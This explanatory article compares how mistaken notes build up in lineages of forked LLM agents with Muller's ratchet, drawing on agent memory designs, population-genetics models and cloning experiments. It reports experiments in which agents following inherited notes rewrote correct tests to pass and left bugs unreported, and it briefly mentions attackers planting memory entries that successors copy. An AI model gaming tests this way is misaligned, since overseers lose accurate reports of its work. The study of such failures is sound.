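# Error accumulation and Muller's ratchet in lineages of agents forked from a predecessor's memory

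## Agents that inherit a predecessor's memory

A developer can start a language-model agent as a copy of an earlier one, including its notes, and can later copy the copy. Some of those notes will be wrong. In organisms that reproduce asexually, harmful mutations build up irreversibly, a process population geneticists call Muller's ratchet. Mistaken notes might build up in the same way along a line of copied agents.

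An agent of this kind is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model reads a task and writes a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's context window, and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is complete. The context window holds a limited amount of text and is the model's only input. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout, so the model itself retains nothing when a session ends. According to Anthropic, every session of its coding agent, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context window, and anything the agent knows from earlier sessions has to come from files.

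### What the memory holds

Agent memory is text or records stored outside the model's weights that the agent reads in later tasks. The largest part is the raw record, a log of what the agent did and observed before anyone draws a lesson from it. In Claude Code, this log contains the user's prompt and every tool call, result and response, and according to Anthropic the software saves it to disk automatically.

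Instruction files are much shorter and usually written by people. For example, a team might list its build commands and conventions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The agent writes its own notes and decides what is worth saving. Claude Code's notes cover the user's preferences, corrections the user has made, decisions about ongoing work and pointers to information stored elsewhere. They can include both facts and lessons drawn from events. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes index, whichever is less, into every new conversation.

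Hermes Agent, developed by Nous Research, has tighter memory limits. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* limits the agent's notes to 2,200 characters, typically 8 to 15 entries, and a profile of the user to another 1,375. Both go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, so the agent reads them every time. Past conversations are kept in a database that the agent has to search.

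Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but does not delete the notes with them. A note may therefore remain after the only evidence that could be used to check it is gone.

### What a fork copies

Forking an agent means starting a new one from a copy of its memory, with the same model weights unless the developer changes them. A lineage is a chain of agents, each forked from the one before, and a generation is the part of a lineage between one fork and the next. Within a generation, the agent updates its memory by adding to it, rewriting part of it or deleting from it, and each such change counts as one update.

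Products differ in which parts of an agent's memory they copy. Forking a Claude Code session copies its conversation history and leaves the original session unchanged. The two sessions share the project's files, so each can see the other's edits. Forked sessions in the same code repository also seem to read and write the same notes, because Claude Code keeps one notes directory per repository.

Hermes does roughly the reverse. According to Nous Research's *Profiles*, its clone command copies the settings, the skills, the persona file and both notes files. Neither this command nor its more thorough version copies the session history, because that can run to tens of gigabytes. The clone therefore receives its predecessor's conclusions without a record of the sessions that produced them. After cloning, the two agents are "independent islands", each with its own notes, so this is the closer match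 to a lineage in the sense above.

An agent can also inherit a summary of its predecessor's work. When work has to move to another machine, Anthropic suggests that developers collect the results they need and put them in a fresh session's prompt, which it considers often more robust than moving transcripts between machines.

| How the successor starts | Raw record | Notes | Room for error at the handover |
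|---|---|---|---|
| Fork of a Claude Code session | A copy, in which a summary may stand in for older messages | The same notes as the original, if both work in one repository | Only in the summary, if there is one |
| Clone of a Hermes profile | None | An exact copy | None from the copying |
| Summary in a fresh session's prompt | None | Whatever the summary keeps | In the summary |

A developer can also copy a memory without intending to pass it to a successor. The memory store described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* creates a permanent version at every change, so the developer can recover earlier contents. Such a stored copy is a snapshot. The discussion of selection and restored snapshots considers whether returning to one can undo a decline.

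### A false note about a test suite

The example used throughout is invented. Agent A maintains the code of an online shop. It runs the integration tests, which check that several parts of the program work together, and two of them fail because the test database has not finished starting up. Ten minutes later it runs them again and they pass. Agent A does not look into the cause and writes a note: "Integration tests are flaky. Failures there can be ignored." (A flaky test passes or fails at random while the code stays the same.) The correct instruction would have been to wait for the database to start.

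The shop's developers then fork agent A, and its successor, agent B, introduces a real fault into the refund calculation. An integration test catches the fault, but agent B has the note and carries on. The log from that first morning would have shown that the database was still loading, but a Hermes-type clone does not receive the log.

Agent B's behaviour is plausible because something similar happens in experiments. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examines notes that language agents draw from harmless interactions and then apply too widely. In one task, the code contained a broken permission check and a correct test exposed it. The agent with a note recognised the bug but rewrote the test so that a user with an unknown role could delete data. Without the note, it kept the failing test and reported the bug. In another task, which involved a faulty fraud check, all six notes written by the model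 Claude Sonnet 5 led the agent to rewrite the correct test, while the agent without memory left the expected values unchanged in all 12 sessions. These are small numbers from selected tasks, and they concern one note and one reader rather than a lineage.

Agent A's entry is a mistaken note, meaning any stored entry that is false, corrupted, out of date or applied in conditions where it does not hold.

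### The question that Muller's ratchet poses

The geneticist Hermann Muller argued in 1964 that in asexual organisms, each offspring inherits all of its parent's harmful mutations and sometimes adds new ones. Once the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations are lost by chance, every remaining individual carries more of them, and only a rare reverse mutation can undo the loss.

Put in terms of agents: among all the forks that descend from agent A, does the least corrupted memory only ever get worse?

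At first sight, forked agents meet the main condition for Muller's ratchet, which is a lack of recombination. Recombination builds one genome, or one memory, from parts of two or more, and it happens in sexual reproduction but not in cloning. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the risks of agents that modify themselves, describes acquired memories as passing straight to offspring "without recombination or dilution". It calls this inheritance Lamarckian, after the old theory that parents pass on what they acquire during life.

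The passage is about privacy, though, and reports no measurement of error. The concern is that an agent many generations removed from the first may carry traces of every group of users its ancestors served, and that this exposure grows linearly with the depth of the lineage. "Without recombination" fits a clone command that copies one parent wholesale, but "without dilution" is harder to accept as a general rule. A memory with room for 8 to 15 entries cannot keep something from every ancestor for long, and mistaken notes may drop out along with everything else.

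Old notes that drop out may be true. Lin and colleagues point out that once an agent's memory loses a safety rule, later generations have no record that the rule existed, and only someone outside the lineage can restore it. Much of the rest of their discussion of inheritance is about attackers who plant harmful entries that successors copy, but honest mistakes can be copied in the same way.

### Exact copying and rewriting

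The comparison with genetics has a central weakness. Organisms acquire many of their mutations when cells copy their DNA, but a fork copies a file, and for practical purposes computers copy files exactly. If agent A's notes contain one false entry, agent B starts with that false entry and no others.

Other ways of producing a successor do introduce copying errors. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model had to write out, as text, the "genome" from which the next model develops. Over three generations of a single lineage, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, so overall more than a quarter contained an error. Every error in that lineage was fatal, because nearly any change to the code broke the program. The experimenters then added comments, which a program carries but never executes, so that an error there could survive. When one did, all 20 offspring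 of the altered model inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

Training one model on another's output also loses information. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats each new model as the product of a random sample from its predecessor, so the rarest knowledge is the most likely to be lost, and likens the resulting decline to Muller's ratchet. This loss happens during inheritance itself, whereas copying a notes file causes no comparable loss at the fork.

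Errors enter notes through updates. Hermes lets an agent add an entry, patch it (replace a span of its text) or remove it. An agent may add a falsehood, patch a correct entry into an incorrect one or remove a note that it will need. Nous Research withdrew a fourth operation, "replace", which overwrote an entire entry. Models used it as if it swapped a single phrase, and so erased the other facts in the entry.

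The size limit makes agents rewrite their notes more often. When a new note would exceed the limit, Hermes rejects it, and the agent has to shorten or remove older entries before trying again. Nous Research recommends merging related entries once the memory is more than 80 per cent full. Claude Code also prompts the agent to merge or drop entries as the notes index nears its limit. An agent might merge Agent A's note with a harmless one about slow unit tests and produce a worse note, "tests in this project are unreliable".

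Forks are free of error except when the memory is summarised at the handover, because the fork is then a rewrite. This exception is easy to overlook. A long Claude Code session may go through compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier messages. According to Anthropic, resuming such a session loads the latest summary, the messages that came after it and any earlier ones it did not replace. A developer who forks such a session gets an accurate copy of a text that already includes a paraphrase.

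### Why updates set the pace

Suppose each update has the same small chance of introducing a mistaken note, and that nothing removes such notes. A lineage that has gone through 200 updates will then hold, on average, the same number of mistakes whether its developers forked it twice or twenty times. The number of forks matters only if each one involves a summary, or if agents do more updating around a handover than they otherwise would. (The chance need not stay the same, of course. One mistaken note may make the next more likely.)

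Experiments on a single agent are relevant to lineages because the latest fork's memory, traced back to agent A, is one file that went through a series of updates, much as it would have if agent A had kept working. Long runs of one agent are also closer to ordinary practice. In a table comparing agents with organisms, Lin and colleagues note that an agent typically saves its changes by updating itself in place, where an organism would produce offspring. The runs have to be long because, as they note in the same survey, each update can look reasonable in isolation while the decline shows only over many updates.

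But a single run contains no competition, so it cannot show whether developers would have kept agent B or discarded it in favour of a sibling with better notes, or how many siblings it takes for at least one clean memory to survive. Muller's argument depends on the size of the population and on which members leave descendants. An experiment with one memory can estimate how fast errors arrive along a line of descent, but inferring what happens to a whole family of forks from that rate requires a model.

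### What forking adds

Forking an agent copies the errors already in its memory. Suppose the developers make two forks of agent A, called B and C, and later make two forks of B, called D and E. The false note about the integration tests is now in all five memories, although only one agent made the mistake. If B records a wrong port number for the staging server before it is forked, B, D and E have that error but C does not. After splitting off, each branch also accumulates its own errors.

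Agreement among forks is therefore poor evidence that a memory is correct. If five agents all call the integration tests flaky, they are repeating a single observation that agent A made one morning. Comparing C's memory with D's would expose the wrong port number, because the two differ on it, but not the note about the tests, which they share. To check that note, someone has to run the tests with the database ready or read agent A's original log, if it still exists.

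A correction, like an error, passes only to descendants forked after it is made. If B works out what happened with the database and deletes the note before D and E fork from it, they start without the note. C, which split off earlier, keeps it until C makes the same discovery or someone edits its memory by hand.

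## How Muller's ratchet works in clonal populations

Whether a family of forks keeps at least one memory free of errors depends on how often errors arise, how harmful each one is and how many forks there are. Population geneticists use the same quantities to study asexual organisms. Muller made his argument in 1964 to explain what organisms gain from sex. In 1974 the geneticist Joseph Felsenstein named the process Muller's ratchet, after the toothed wheel that can turn in only one direction. The mathematician John Haigh published the first formal model of it in 1978, and later work still starts from that model.

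### One generation in Haigh's model

Haigh's population has N individuals in every generation, and each carries some number k of harmful mutations. An individual's fitness is (1 − s)^k, so each mutation reduces it by the same proportion, s. With s = 0.05, an individual with one mutation leaves on average 95 offspring for every 100 that a mutation-free individual leaves, and one with three mutations leaves about 86.

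The next generation also has N places. The model fills each place by drawing a parent at random, with probability proportional to its fitness, so some parents get several offspring and others get none. Each offspring inherits all its parent's mutations and gains a random number of new ones, which follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for a count of rare, independent events) with mean U. If U = 0.1, about 90.5 per cent of offspring gain no new mutation, 9 per cent gain one and 0.5 per cent gain more. The parents then die, and the draw starts again.

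In Haigh's model, mutations never revert and each offspring has one parent, so an offspring's load is never lower than its parent's. The model also leaves out beneficial mutations. The population size N stays constant however unfit the population becomes, so fitness can decline forever without the population dying out.

### The expected size of the least-loaded class

The least-loaded class consists of the individuals with the fewest mutations, which at the start have none. Assuming a population so large that chance averages out gives a formula for the expected size of this class.

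Only mutation-free parents can have mutation-free offspring, and each of their offspring has probability e^(−U) of gaining no new mutation. If W is the average fitness of the population, each mutation-free parent leaves 1/W offspring on average, of which e^(−U)/W are mutation-free. The number of mutation-free individuals stays constant when e^(−U)/W equals one, so W = e^(−U). With U = 0.1, average fitness settles at about 0.905, whatever the value of s.

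The average load does depend on s. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, show that if loads follow a Poisson distribution with mean m, selection lowers the mean to m(1 − s) and mutation then raises it by U, while the distribution stays Poisson. The two effects balance when m(1 − s) + U = m, which gives m = U/s. In a Poisson distribution with that mean, the proportion of zeros is e^(−U/s). The expected number of mutation-free individuals is therefore

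n0 = N·exp(−U/s).

In a population of N = 1,000 with U = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the average individual carries two mutations and about 135 individuals carry none. If s is 0.02 instead, the average individual carries five and only about 7 individuals carry none.

| Harmful mutations carried | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, s = 0.05 | 135 | 271 | 271 | 180 | 90 | 36 | 17 |
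| Individuals, s = 0.02 | 7 | 34 | 84 | 140 | 175 | 175 | 384 |

Selection takes longer to remove milder mutations, so they leave fewer individuals mutation-free. Average fitness is the same in both populations, since five mutations at 2 per cent each reduce it by about as much as two at 5 per cent. Measuring average fitness alone would therefore not show that one population has far fewer mutation-free members to lose.

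### How the class disappears

At the balance point, each mutation-free individual leaves one mutation-free offspring on average, but the number varies. From one generation to the next, a class of 135 typically changes by about 11 individuals, or 8 per cent. A class of 7 typically changes by two or three, or more than a third.

When the mutation-free class shrinks by chance, selection pushes it back somewhat towards its expected size, because the population's average fitness falls and the remaining members face weaker competition. Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026), in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, list approximations from earlier work in which halving the class raises the average load by about 0.3 mutations. This gives each surviving member an advantage of roughly 0.3 × s, or 1.5 per cent a generation with s = 0.05 and 0.6 per cent with s = 0.02. An advantage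 of 0.6 per cent is almost no help to a class that has dropped to three individuals.

With s = 0.02, the chance that a class of the expected size leaves no mutation-free offspring in a single generation is about 1 in 860. With s = 0.05, it is about 1 in 10^63. The class tends to drift downwards over several generations before it vanishes, but the comparison shows why the ratchet clicks so much more often in the population with milder mutations.

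The ratchet eventually clicks in any finite population. Even if every individual were mutation-free, there would be a tiny chance that every offspring would gain a mutation. The chance of losing the mutation-free class in any generation is never lower than this, so the loss is certain given unlimited time, though it may take longer than any real population will exist. Heinzel and colleagues cite a proof of the same result for a continuous-time version of the model.

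After a click, individuals with one mutation become the least-loaded class, which is larger at first than the formula predicts. On Haigh's assumptions, it contains about 313 individuals immediately after a click with s = 0.05. The class shrinks as the average load catches up, and after ln(U/s)/s generations it is down to about 1.6 times its expected size. That takes about 14 generations with s = 0.05 and about 80 with s = 0.02. The class is then vulnerable to chance loss again, and the cycle repeats with everyone carrying one more mutation.

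*Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, a simulation study of bacteria that take up DNA from their surroundings, distinguishes a click, the loss of the least-loaded class, from fixation, in which one mutation spreads to every member of the population. After a click, individuals may still carry different mutations. If one has mutation A and another has mutation B, recombination can produce an offspring with neither, but only until one of the mutations becomes fixed.

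The least-mutated class can be lost because its members happen to leave no offspring, or because all their offspring carry new mutations. Lynch, Burger and colleagues (1993) compare the two in *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations*. For a small class of X individuals in a large population, the probability that none leaves offspring is about e^(−X), and the probability that X descendants all gain a mutation is (1 − e^(−U))^X. For three individuals and U = 0.1, these probabilities are about 5 per cent and 0.09 per cent, so chance in reproduction is the main cause of loss. With U = 1, the second rises to about 25 per cent and mutation becomes the main cause.

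### How often the ratchet clicks

In Haigh's simulations, the average time between clicks was roughly proportional to n0 when n0 was between 1 and about 25. Outside that range, n0 predicts the time between clicks poorly. Heinzel and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with N = 10,000, U = 0.04 and s = 0.01. The expected size of the mutation-free class was about 183, larger than the 135 in the worked case above, but the ratchet clicked at least once within 2,000 generations in 942 of the populations, because the class recovers slowly from chance losses when s is this small.

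No simple exact formula for the rate is known, because each equation introduces another unknown. The growth of the least-loaded class depends on the average load in the whole population. The change in the average load depends on how much loads vary between individuals, the change in that variance depends on how lopsided the distribution is, and so on without end. Most researchers avoid this problem by estimating the average load from the size of the least-loaded class alone. According to Heinzel and colleagues, this estimate works well for many parameter values but is wrong by up to a factor of two for others, even in large populations.

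Etheridge and colleagues give a rule of thumb based on γ = (U/s)/ln(NU). Below γ = 0.5, clicks are exponentially rare. Between 0.5 and 1, their rate follows a power law. Above 1, clicks are very frequent and the approximations behind the rule stop working. The population with s = 0.05 has γ = 0.43, so its clicks should be exponentially rare, while the one with s = 0.02 has γ = 1.09, so its clicks should be very frequent. The abrupt change at 0.5 also appears in the simulations, though it shifts to higher values of γ when NU is very large.

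The 2026 result applies to populations large enough that chance has only a small effect. Heinzel and colleagues start from the exact solutions for an infinite population and calculate how much a finite N changes the expected average load and the expected size of the mutation-free class. They prove that the error in these corrections shrinks as 1/N² for fixed U, s and time. After the initial adjustment, the correction to the average load is (e^(U/s) − 1)/(2Ns). With s = 0.05, this adds about 0.06 mutations to an average of two. With s = 0.02, it adds about 3.7 to an average of five, which is too large a change for the approximation to be trusted.

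These corrections point to a second quantity, ψ = N·s·exp(−U/s), which is s times n0. Clicks should be rare when ψ is much larger than 1. When ψ is around 1 or below, Heinzel and colleagues expect the time to a click to be on the order of 1/s generations. ψ is 6.8 in the population with s = 0.05 and 0.13 in the one with s = 0.02, where 1/s is 50 generations. In their simulations ψ is 1.8, which helps to explain why nearly all of those populations clicked despite having 183 clean members. Heinzel and colleagues call this a partial answer. The theorem covers averages over a fixed period, and the argument from those averages to a click rate is still heuristic.

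### Tournament selection

The ratchet's rate is easier to calculate in the tournament version, where the individual with fewer mutations has the same advantage whether its competitor has one more or twenty more. A developer who compares two forks and keeps the better one, however narrow the margin, applies a rule of this kind.

Under tournament selection, predicting the size of the mutation-free class requires only its current proportion of the population, x, which removes the endless chain of dependence. In a very large population, x changes each generation by roughly s·x(1 − x) − U·x. The first term is the gain from competing against everyone else, and the second is the loss to new mutations. Heinzel and colleagues report that mathematicians have recently worked out the click rate for conditions in which the class lasts a long time.

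Tournament selection also protects the mutation-free class less than Haigh's rule does when mutations are mild. If U is smaller than s, the mutation-free proportion settles at 1 − U/s, so with U = 0.1 and s = 0.2 half the population remains mutation-free. If U is larger than s, the class disappears however large the population is. Both worked cases have U larger than s, so under tournament selection both would lose their mutation-free individuals even without chance losses. Haigh's rule protects the class because the class's advantage grows as the rest of the population accumulates more mutations.

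### A single line of descent

When N = 1, the individual has no competitors, so its offspring replaces it whether or not the offspring has gained a mutation. The value of s therefore affects how much damage the mutations do, but not how fast they accumulate. The exceptions are mutations that kill or sterilise, because they end the line.

Load then rises by an average of U mutations per generation. A line stays free of mutations for t generations with probability e^(−Ut). With U = 0.2, a line of 30 generations has an expected load of six mutations and a probability of e^(−6), or about 0.25 per cent, of having none. Half of all such lines have gained at least one mutation by the fourth generation.

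A few competitors slow the accumulation of mutations only slightly. Lynch and colleagues show that when N·s is well below 1, mutations accumulate slightly more slowly than they arise, with the rate reduced by a fraction of roughly N·s. Five individuals with s = 0.02 would slow the accumulation by about a tenth.

Geneticists call a population deliberately kept this small a mutation-accumulation line. They use such lines to study the effects of mutations when selection is too weak to remove them. *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* describes 55 lines of inbred mice that experimenters maintained for 21 generations by mating brothers with sisters. These mice were not clones, but keeping each line to a single breeding pair also weakened selection. With bacteria, experimenters usually pick one colony at random and use it to start the next. A colony grows from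 a single cell, so every transfer reduces the line to one individual.

Such a bacterial line still undergoes some selection, because its population size (N) is one only at each transfer. A colony of about 10^8 cells has grown for roughly 25 generations, during which slow-growing mutants produce fewer descendants and become less likely to found the next colony.

### Mutational meltdown and error catastrophe

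Muller's ratchet is easily confused with mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations shrink the population and the smaller population then accumulates mutations faster. Haigh's model of the ratchet excludes this feedback by keeping the population size, N, constant.

Lynch and colleagues modelled a population whose size, N, can fall. Each adult produces R offspring, mutations reduce the proportion that survive, and the environment can support at most K adults. All members of a new asexual population descend from one founder, so at first they hardly differ, selection has little to act on, and mutations accumulate quickly. As differences build up, selection becomes more effective and the load grows at a slower, steady rate. The meltdown begins when average survival drops below 1/R, because each adult then leaves, on average, fewer than one surviving offspring. If R = 10 and each mutation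 reduces survival by 5 per cent, this happens at an average load of about 45 mutations per individual.

When U is high, a larger population delays extinction only modestly. In the simulations with U = 1 and s = 0.025, raising K from 32 to 2,048 lengthened the time to extinction by about half. Haigh's formula gives a mutation-free proportion of e^(−40) for these values, so no realistic population would contain a mutation-free individual. Selection removed about 42 per cent of new mutations with K = 100 and about 67 per cent with K = 10,000. When U is below about 0.1, by contrast, time to extinction is roughly proportional to K.

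In the same simulations, moderately harmful mutations were the most dangerous. Very mild mutations accumulate fast but do little damage, and selection removes very harmful ones before they can spread. Except in very small populations with high mutation rates, the value of s that led to extinction soonest was around 0.1 or less.

An error catastrophe can happen without bad luck, even in an infinite population. The chemist Manfred Eigen described it in 1971 for self-copying molecules. In his simplest case, one sequence copies itself faster than all others by a fixed factor, and every copy has some chance of containing an error. Above a certain error rate, the best sequence produces correct copies too slowly to persist. If a mutation-free type outreproduces all others by 5 per cent and U = 0.1, each generation multiplies its share by at most 1.05 × 0.905, or 0.95, so it disappears.

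The same arithmetic removes the mutation-free class under tournament selection when U is larger than s. This loss does not occur in Haigh's model, where a fraction e^(−U/s) of an infinite population always remains mutation-free. A larger population slows the ratchet and helps somewhat against meltdown, but it makes no difference past an error threshold, where only a lower error rate or stronger selection can preserve the best type.

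### Tests in viruses and bacteria

The first clear evidence from a virus came in 1990, when Lin Chao studied φ6, an RNA virus that infects bacteria. He put 20 lineages through repeated bottlenecks, reducing each to very few individuals every time, and their fitness fell significantly. Beneficial, reverse and compensatory mutations were not enough to stop the decline over the range he observed. Compensatory mutations offset the harm of an earlier mutation without undoing it.

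Other viruses behave similarly. *The Signatures of Natural Selection and Molecular Evolution* followed a fungal virus through repeated transfers and found mostly neutral or harmful changes in fitness. It cites comparable results for several RNA viruses, including HIV-1. It also found signs that selection had favoured beneficial mutations at a few sites.

RNA viruses have extremely high mutation rates, so evidence from them might not apply to organisms with DNA genomes. For this reason, Andersson and Hughes (1996) studied the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* in *Muller's ratchet decreases fitness of a DNA-based microbe*. They grew 444 lineages under conditions that kept selection weak. After about 1,700 generations, 1 per cent of the lineages grew noticeably more slowly.

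Growth visibly declined in only four or five of the 444 lineages. If the risk was the same in each generation, a visibly damaging mutation took hold in a given line about six times per million generations. The total rate was presumably higher, because milder damage would not have caused an obvious loss of growth. Still, a clonal line with a low enough error rate can remain in good condition for a very long time, even with bottlenecks.

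Evidence from wild bacteria also casts doubt on how far the laboratory result extends. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* examines a close relative of *Salmonella*. *E. coli* needs 59 individually essential genes to make all of its amino acids, and mutations disable a given gene at a rate of between one in ten million and one in a million per generation. Yet most natural *E. coli* strains outside the *Shigella* group can still make all of their amino acids, whereas the laboratory *Salmonella* lineages, which could not acquire genes from other bacteria, sometimes lost the ability to make one. Bacteria reproduce clonally, but in nature they are protected by large populations and DNA exchange, both of which the experiments removed.

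One experiment found the opposite. *Frequent Beneficial Mutations during Single-Colony Serial Transfer* followed 40 lines of the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* through single-colony bottlenecks, a procedure that had reduced fitness in bacteria, yeast, worms and flies. The pneumococcus lines became fitter because they adapted to surviving the short period between the end of growth and the next transfer. Bottlenecked lines may therefore not decline if beneficial mutations are common enough and selection has time to act on them between transfers. The improvement was specific to the conditions of the experiment, and a cell that survives well on a laboratory plate may be no fitter elsewhere.

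### Mice cloned from clones

In spring 2026, a team led by Teruhiko Wakayama at the University of Yamanashi in Japan reported the longest series of repeated cloning in a mammal. The team began in 2005 with one female mouse. They moved the nucleus of one of her cells into an egg cell whose nucleus they had removed, raised the resulting clone, and then cloned the clone. According to the Sunday Times' *Mouse study shows repeated cloning causes grave genetic mutations* (2026), they repeated this every three to four months and produced 1,206 mice. National Geographic's *This is what happened when a scientist made a clone* reports more than 30,000 attempts.

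*Successful serial recloning in the mouse over multiple generations* (2013) reported that mouse cloning had not become less efficient over 25 generations, by which point the team had produced more than 500 viable offspring from the original donor. The team concluded that recloning could probably continue indefinitely, but Wakayama later pointed out that they had not sequenced any genomes.

Birth rates began to fall after the 27th generation and dropped rapidly after the 40th, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026). The success rate had at one point exceeded 15 per cent. By the 57th generation it was 0.6 per cent, according to the Greek newspaper report Ta Nea's *Μεταλλακτική κατάρρευση* (2026). The mice of the 58th generation looked normal but died within days of birth. The team sequenced ten clones from different generations and found a mutation rate about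 three times that of mice born through natural mating. *Les « serial cloneurs » de Yamanashi* (2026), a geneticist's commentary on the study, mentions both point mutations, which change a single letter of the DNA, and larger rearrangements.

Fertility followed a similar course. When mated with ordinary males, clones up to the 20th generation had about ten pups per litter, as many as ordinary females, but later generations had smaller litters. Natural mating also reversed some of the damage. Even females of the 57th generation had healthy offspring with fewer mutations, and Nature Asia reports normal placentas and better fertility among their grand-offspring.

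Wakayama's team interpret the result as support for Muller's ratchet and, according to Ta Nea, as the first empirical evidence of mutational meltdown in a mammal. The experiment shows that a clonal line of mammals accumulates damaging mutations and can go extinct, but it is less clear that it demonstrates the ratchet in Haigh's sense. The series produced an average of about 21 mice per generation, all descended from one donor, and only mice that developed to adulthood could become donors. This setup is much closer to a mutation-accumulation line, with selection against the worst mutations, than to a large population losing its best members by chance.

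There are other reasons for caution. Nuclear transfer is a harsh procedure that alters the placenta in every generation of clones, so the method, as well as inheritance, may cause some of the difficulty. The team ran one series from one founder, and Wakayama says the cause of death in the final generation is unknown. The delay is perhaps the most instructive part, because the 2013 measurements of the mice's health and birth rates were correct but the team's prediction from them was wrong.

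### A clonal fish that has lasted

The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, is hard to explain with any simple version of the theory. All Amazon mollies are female, and their daughters are normally clones. A female needs sperm from a male of a related species for her eggs to start developing, but the offspring usually inherit none of his DNA. By one estimate, the species has lasted about 500,000 generations, far more than the few thousand that Lynch and colleagues considered likely for a strictly asexual lineage without a very large population.

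Geneticists have proposed an explanation based on the fish's origin as a hybrid of two other species, which left each fish with two different versions of many genes. If a mutation disables one version, the other may still work. A little DNA from males also seems to enter the lineage occasionally, bringing in undamaged sequences. Compensatory mutations may help as well. Researchers have not established how much each mechanism contributes.

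## How one mistaken note produces others

In Haigh's model, every individual has the same expected number of new mutations, U, however many it already carries. But an agent acts on its notes and then writes more notes about what happened, so one false note can lead to another. Errors may therefore accumulate faster than they would with a constant U.

### From a note to an action to a new note

In the invented example, agent B relies on the inherited note about flaky tests and ignores a real failure in its refund change. The log of that session contains a code change, passing unit tests, one failing integration test and a completed task. When agent B later draws lessons from its logs, it writes, "Refund changes are ready to merge once the unit tests pass." The new note does not mention flaky tests, and agent B can write it without seeing the old note.

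Agent B's decision to ignore a real failure is an example of error propagation, in which a stored error affects later behaviour. The note about refunds is an example of error reproduction, in which a stored error shapes an agent's experience and then reappears in a new note based on that experience. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) distinguish the two because reproduction lets an error outlast the note that first contained it.

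Propagation is fairly easy to document. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent working on GitLab, a code-hosting site. One task asked for repositories with more than 100 stars that the user had contributed to, and the expected answer was "N/A". The step that wrote the agent's lessons had access to this answer and produced a lesson advising "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved the lesson in three related tasks where the correct answers were named repositories, answered "N/A", and failed all eight attempts at each task. The lesson was true as worded, but the agent applied it where its condition did not hold.

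The developers later hid the expected answers from the lesson-writing step and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson was to sort the user's projects by stars and check the counts, and the agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks. Because the developers made both changes together, it is impossible to tell from the comparison which one mattered.

Before a mistaken note can produce another, an agent must draw a lesson from its log, and this step can also correct the error. If agent B's log included a customer's complaint about a wrong refund, agent B might conclude that integration tests matter. The risk of another mistaken note is greater when a failed run is recorded as a success. ReasoningBank, a memory system, draws short lessons from every task and labels each one a success or a failure based on a judge model's verdict. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules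 Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that some lessons labelled as successes came from failed runs, and that the system words its lessons as positive guidance either way.

### Two stores and a family tree

The formal account in *More Memory, Worse Agents* gives the agent two stores. The trajectory store holds a record of each past task: the instruction, what the agent did and observed, and whether it succeeded. The abstraction store holds the rules, summaries and skills drawn from those records, which are notes in the sense used here. For each training task, an agent with both stores goes through five steps:

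1. It retrieves entries from the stores, up to a fixed limit.
2. It works on the task with those entries in its context window.
3. It adds the new record to the trajectory store.
4. It selects some records and writes a candidate note from them.
5. It adds the candidate to the abstraction store, perhaps after filtering it or merging it with other notes.

An error can travel from an old note into a record at step 2 and from the record into a new note at step 4.

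So that this descent can be traced, each record lists the notes that were in the agent's context at the time. A new note's parents are all the notes listed on the records behind it, and its descendants are the notes that later derive from it, directly or through other notes. These links form a provenance graph. The refund note has agent A's entry as a parent, but its parents also include every other note that agent B had in view that day, even those it ignored. The graph therefore shows which notes an agent was exposed to, and some of a note's parents may have had no influence on it.

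An individual in Haigh's model has one parent, whereas a note can have dozens. In AutoRefine, a system that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison, the agent writes notes from up to eight records at a time. Each record was made with up to five notes in context, so one set of records can supply up to 40 parents. If 2 per cent of the notes in use were false and the 40 parents were drawn independently, the chance that at least one was false would be 55 per cent. The actual chance would usually be lower because the same notes recur across records, but by this count a few false notes can still have many descendants.

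### What q, α and η measure

Since nobody has a complete list of false notes, the account starts from a label. A fixed test flags some notes as harmful. A note without a flag may be sound, or the test may never have classified it. Three probabilities then describe a single occasion on which the agent writes a note:

- **q** is the chance that the records behind it include at least one made with a flagged note in context.
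- **α** is the chance that the new note is itself flagged, given that exposure.
- **η** is the chance that the new note enters the memory, given both the exposure and the flag.

Their product, q × α × η, is the chance that the agent writes and stores a flagged note with a flagged parent. With the invented values q = 0.4, α = 0.25 and η = 0.5, 400 of 1,000 new notes have a flagged parent, 100 of those are themselves flagged, and 50 of those (5 per cent of all new notes) enter the memory. The overall rate at which flagged notes enter the memory may be higher, because agents also write bad notes from unexposed records.

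Wang and colleagues warn that α is not "an offspring count, a causal effect, or a growth factor". It is not a causal effect because it is 0.25 however many of the other 600 notes are flagged. If a quarter of them are flagged too, having a flagged parent made no difference to the rate. If only 2 per cent are, flagged parents and flagged offspring are correlated, but something else could still explain both.

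A simple model, also with invented numbers, shows what a growth factor would require. Suppose each update adds u mistaken notes from fresh causes, each existing mistaken note produces r more on average, and maintenance removes each with probability d. If r is less than d, the expected number of mistaken notes settles at u/(d − r). With u = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the expected number is two if mistaken notes produce no others and five if r = 0.03. If r reaches 0.05, the number rises until the memory is full. The formula has the same form as Haigh's U/s, with d − r in place of s, so mistaken notes producing other notes would affect the balance much as weaker selection would.

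Whether r exceeds d in real agents matters a great deal for a long lineage, but q × α × η is not enough to determine it, because the product covers one occasion of note-writing and maintenance may change all three terms before the next. An agent could make q zero by excluding every exposed record from note-writing, or keep flagged notes out of its memory by rejecting every flagged candidate. Both measures depend on flagging the right notes in time.

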